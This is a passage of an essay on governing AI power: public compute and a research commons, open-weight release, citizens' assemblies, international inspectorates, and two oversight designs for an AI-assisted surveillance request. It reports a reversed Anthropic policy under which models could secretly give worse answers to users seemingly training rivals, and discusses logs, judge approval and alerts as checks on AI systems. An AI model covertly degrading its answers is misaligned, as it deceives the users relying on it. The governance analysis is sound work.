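Without a law requiring such refusals, the government could buy more obedient models, and the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic makes that easier. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies in May.

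### Public computing and open models

Public compute would give universities and small organisations access to chips without a private developer's permission. The existing projects are tiny by industry standards. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip is counted as one H100, OpenAI used about 320 times as much computing power in December 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate. A public project could still test other people's models or train smaller ones, which costs far less than training a frontier model.

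Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, makes a more ambitious proposal in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*: a research commons in which universities, companies, governments and charities share computing, staff and advanced models. As an example of the problem, he describes an Anthropic policy under which its models could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed it was entitled to set such a policy.

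He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push researchers towards new ideas. A company that lent its best model to the commons could threaten to withdraw it, so researchers would need a contract that let them publish unwelcome findings and keep their access afterwards. Governments could block the project by refusing to pay. If they did pay, officials could reward friendly researchers with computing time unless an independent board allocated it.

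Open-weight release divides power further, because anyone who downloads a model can keep using it after the developer changes its mind. The main objection is that users can remove a model's safeguards and misuse it. Allen and colleagues want an international agreement against unregulated open release. Konwinski takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but argues that giving more researchers access to advanced AI helps them find mistakes.

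The reply is a good argument for a research commons, but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous models. Researchers can study a model on a secure computer, and its owner can then fix the flaws they find. Once a model is published, people who have downloaded a flawed copy do not have to install the fix. The case for open release is stronger when similar models are already public, because one more adds little to what a criminal can do.

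Developers can block open release by keeping their models private, and governments can restrict it by law. Open release can also serve people who are already powerful. A company that earns its money from cloud computing or advertising can give models away to hurt rivals that sell them. A government can run a downloaded model without the developer's continued cooperation, which removes one of the few parties that might have refused to help.

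### Citizens' panels

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. In this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic combined the popular statements into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, though the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

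OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with ways of collecting public views. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and changed some, but not all, of the rules for model behaviour that respondents disagreed with. These exercises influenced the companies but did not bind them, because each company decided which results to use.

*Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) argues that democratic processes can make the use of power over AI legitimate. This requires a company or government to transfer some of its authority to the public, which the corporate surveys did not do. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes citizens' assemblies whose decisions would be binding. One national assembly would decide the broad purposes for which people may use AI. Others would cover particular fields. An assembly on elderly care, for example, might include care home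 residents, their relatives, staff and owners.

Parliaments might refuse to share their authority with such an assembly, and a leader can ignore its proposals even after promising to respect them. President Macron said in 2019 that he would pass on the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. A sponsor can also influence the result by choosing the question and the expert witnesses. For example, a company could ask a panel how politely its chatbot should refuse a request, without asking whether the company should build a more powerful model. Letting the assembly add questions and call its own witnesses would make it harder for a sponsor to influence the result this way.

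### International bodies

Proposals for an international body take two main forms. One is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The other is a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European centre for particle physics. Member countries would pay for the laboratory and decide together what it could build. In stricter versions, only the laboratory could train models above a certain level.

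Allen and colleagues suggest an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members would promise not to be the first to use AI weapons against another country's civilians or essential infrastructure. In return, members would keep control over the use of AI within their own borders. Such an agreement could reduce the danger of war, but it would leave governments free to use AI against their own citizens.

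The United States and China could each block an effective agreement, since an inspection scheme would achieve little without the countries that have the leading developers. An agreement between them would face the same commitment problem as the Baruch plan. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre fairly easily, but would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. If governments instead set up a joint laboratory, the host country could seize its computers, and the member governments might use its models to strengthen their own rule.

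The inspectors would also have to answer to somebody. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response. Allen and colleagues also mention the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with caution. The governments that control the task force can hold it to account, but many of the countries it lists are not members.

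Since 1993, people who believe a World Bank project has harmed them have been able to complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates independently. The Bank's board then decides what to do, so complainants can demand an explanation but cannot impose consequences. A similar panel for AI would let outsiders challenge an international AI body, and it would be stronger if a court could enforce its findings.

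### A surveillance request under two designs

Suppose an American security agency wants a frontier model to search for crimes by combining camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications, all of which the government can lawfully obtain. The model would then request warrants and recommend prosecutions. O'Keefe uses a similar example to show how a government could investigate its opponents and ignore its allies, even if every crime it found were real.

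Under O'Keefe's design, the request would go through these steps:

1. The agency builds and tests a prototype with money from Congress. It does not need approval for this, but it briefs the relevant committees.
2. The president sends Congress a description of the model, its safeguards and test results, who may use it, and for what.
3. The expert staff of both parties examine the proposal.
4. Both chambers must pass a law approving it, and they can add conditions such as an expiry date. The president then signs the law.
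5. Congress monitors the system. It could provide that breaking any condition cancels the approval, and officials or suppliers who knowingly use AI without approval face penalties.

A second design would allow the deployment but control each search. It combines law-following AI, approval by several parties, and the logs and automatic warnings that Forethought recommends. An official requests a search, a judge must approve it, and the model refuses if it classifies the search as illegal. A record of each search goes to a court or congressional committee, and software alerts that body to suspicious patterns.

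| | Approval by Congress | Control of each search |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree? | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | The official and a judge, with the model able to refuse |
| Who learns of it? | The committees and their experts, and the public unless the details are classified | The judge and the body that receives the logs |
| Who can stop it? | Either chamber before deployment; later, Congress can let approval expire | The judge or the model before a search; a court afterwards |

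Suppose the agency now asks the system to investigate 500 people who donated to the opposition. In the first design, members of Congress might never see the list unless they had required regular reports on whom the agency investigated. In the second, the judge could see that all 500 had supported the same party. The Constitution forbids officials to single people out for prosecution because of their politics, but defendants can rarely prove that this happened. If the agency split the list into 500 separate requests, each might look ordinary to the judge and the model. The body that received the logs would have the best chance of noticing the pattern.

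Those logs may become less informative. Forethought argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they leave records and reason in writing. But Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models act as they do. Even if the models' written reasoning became useless, a log could still record whom the agency had searched for.

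A president whose party controlled Congress could get approval for a system with few safeguards. The agency might also call its real investigations "testing", which O'Keefe's design permits without approval, so the law would have to define testing narrowly. The penalties may deter few officials, because the president can pardon federal crimes. O'Keefe compares the penalties to those in the Antideficiency Act, which bans federal spending that Congress has not authorised, but nobody is known to have been convicted under that act. In the second design, the judge should have to approve changes to the model as well as searches, because retraining could stop it from refusing requests.

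Both designs fail if nobody outside the agency knows that the system exists. Forethought wants to make it easier for national security staff to report abuses to Congress. An agency that had automated most of its work would have fewer staff who could report abuses, so Congress would also need the right to inspect the agency's computers.
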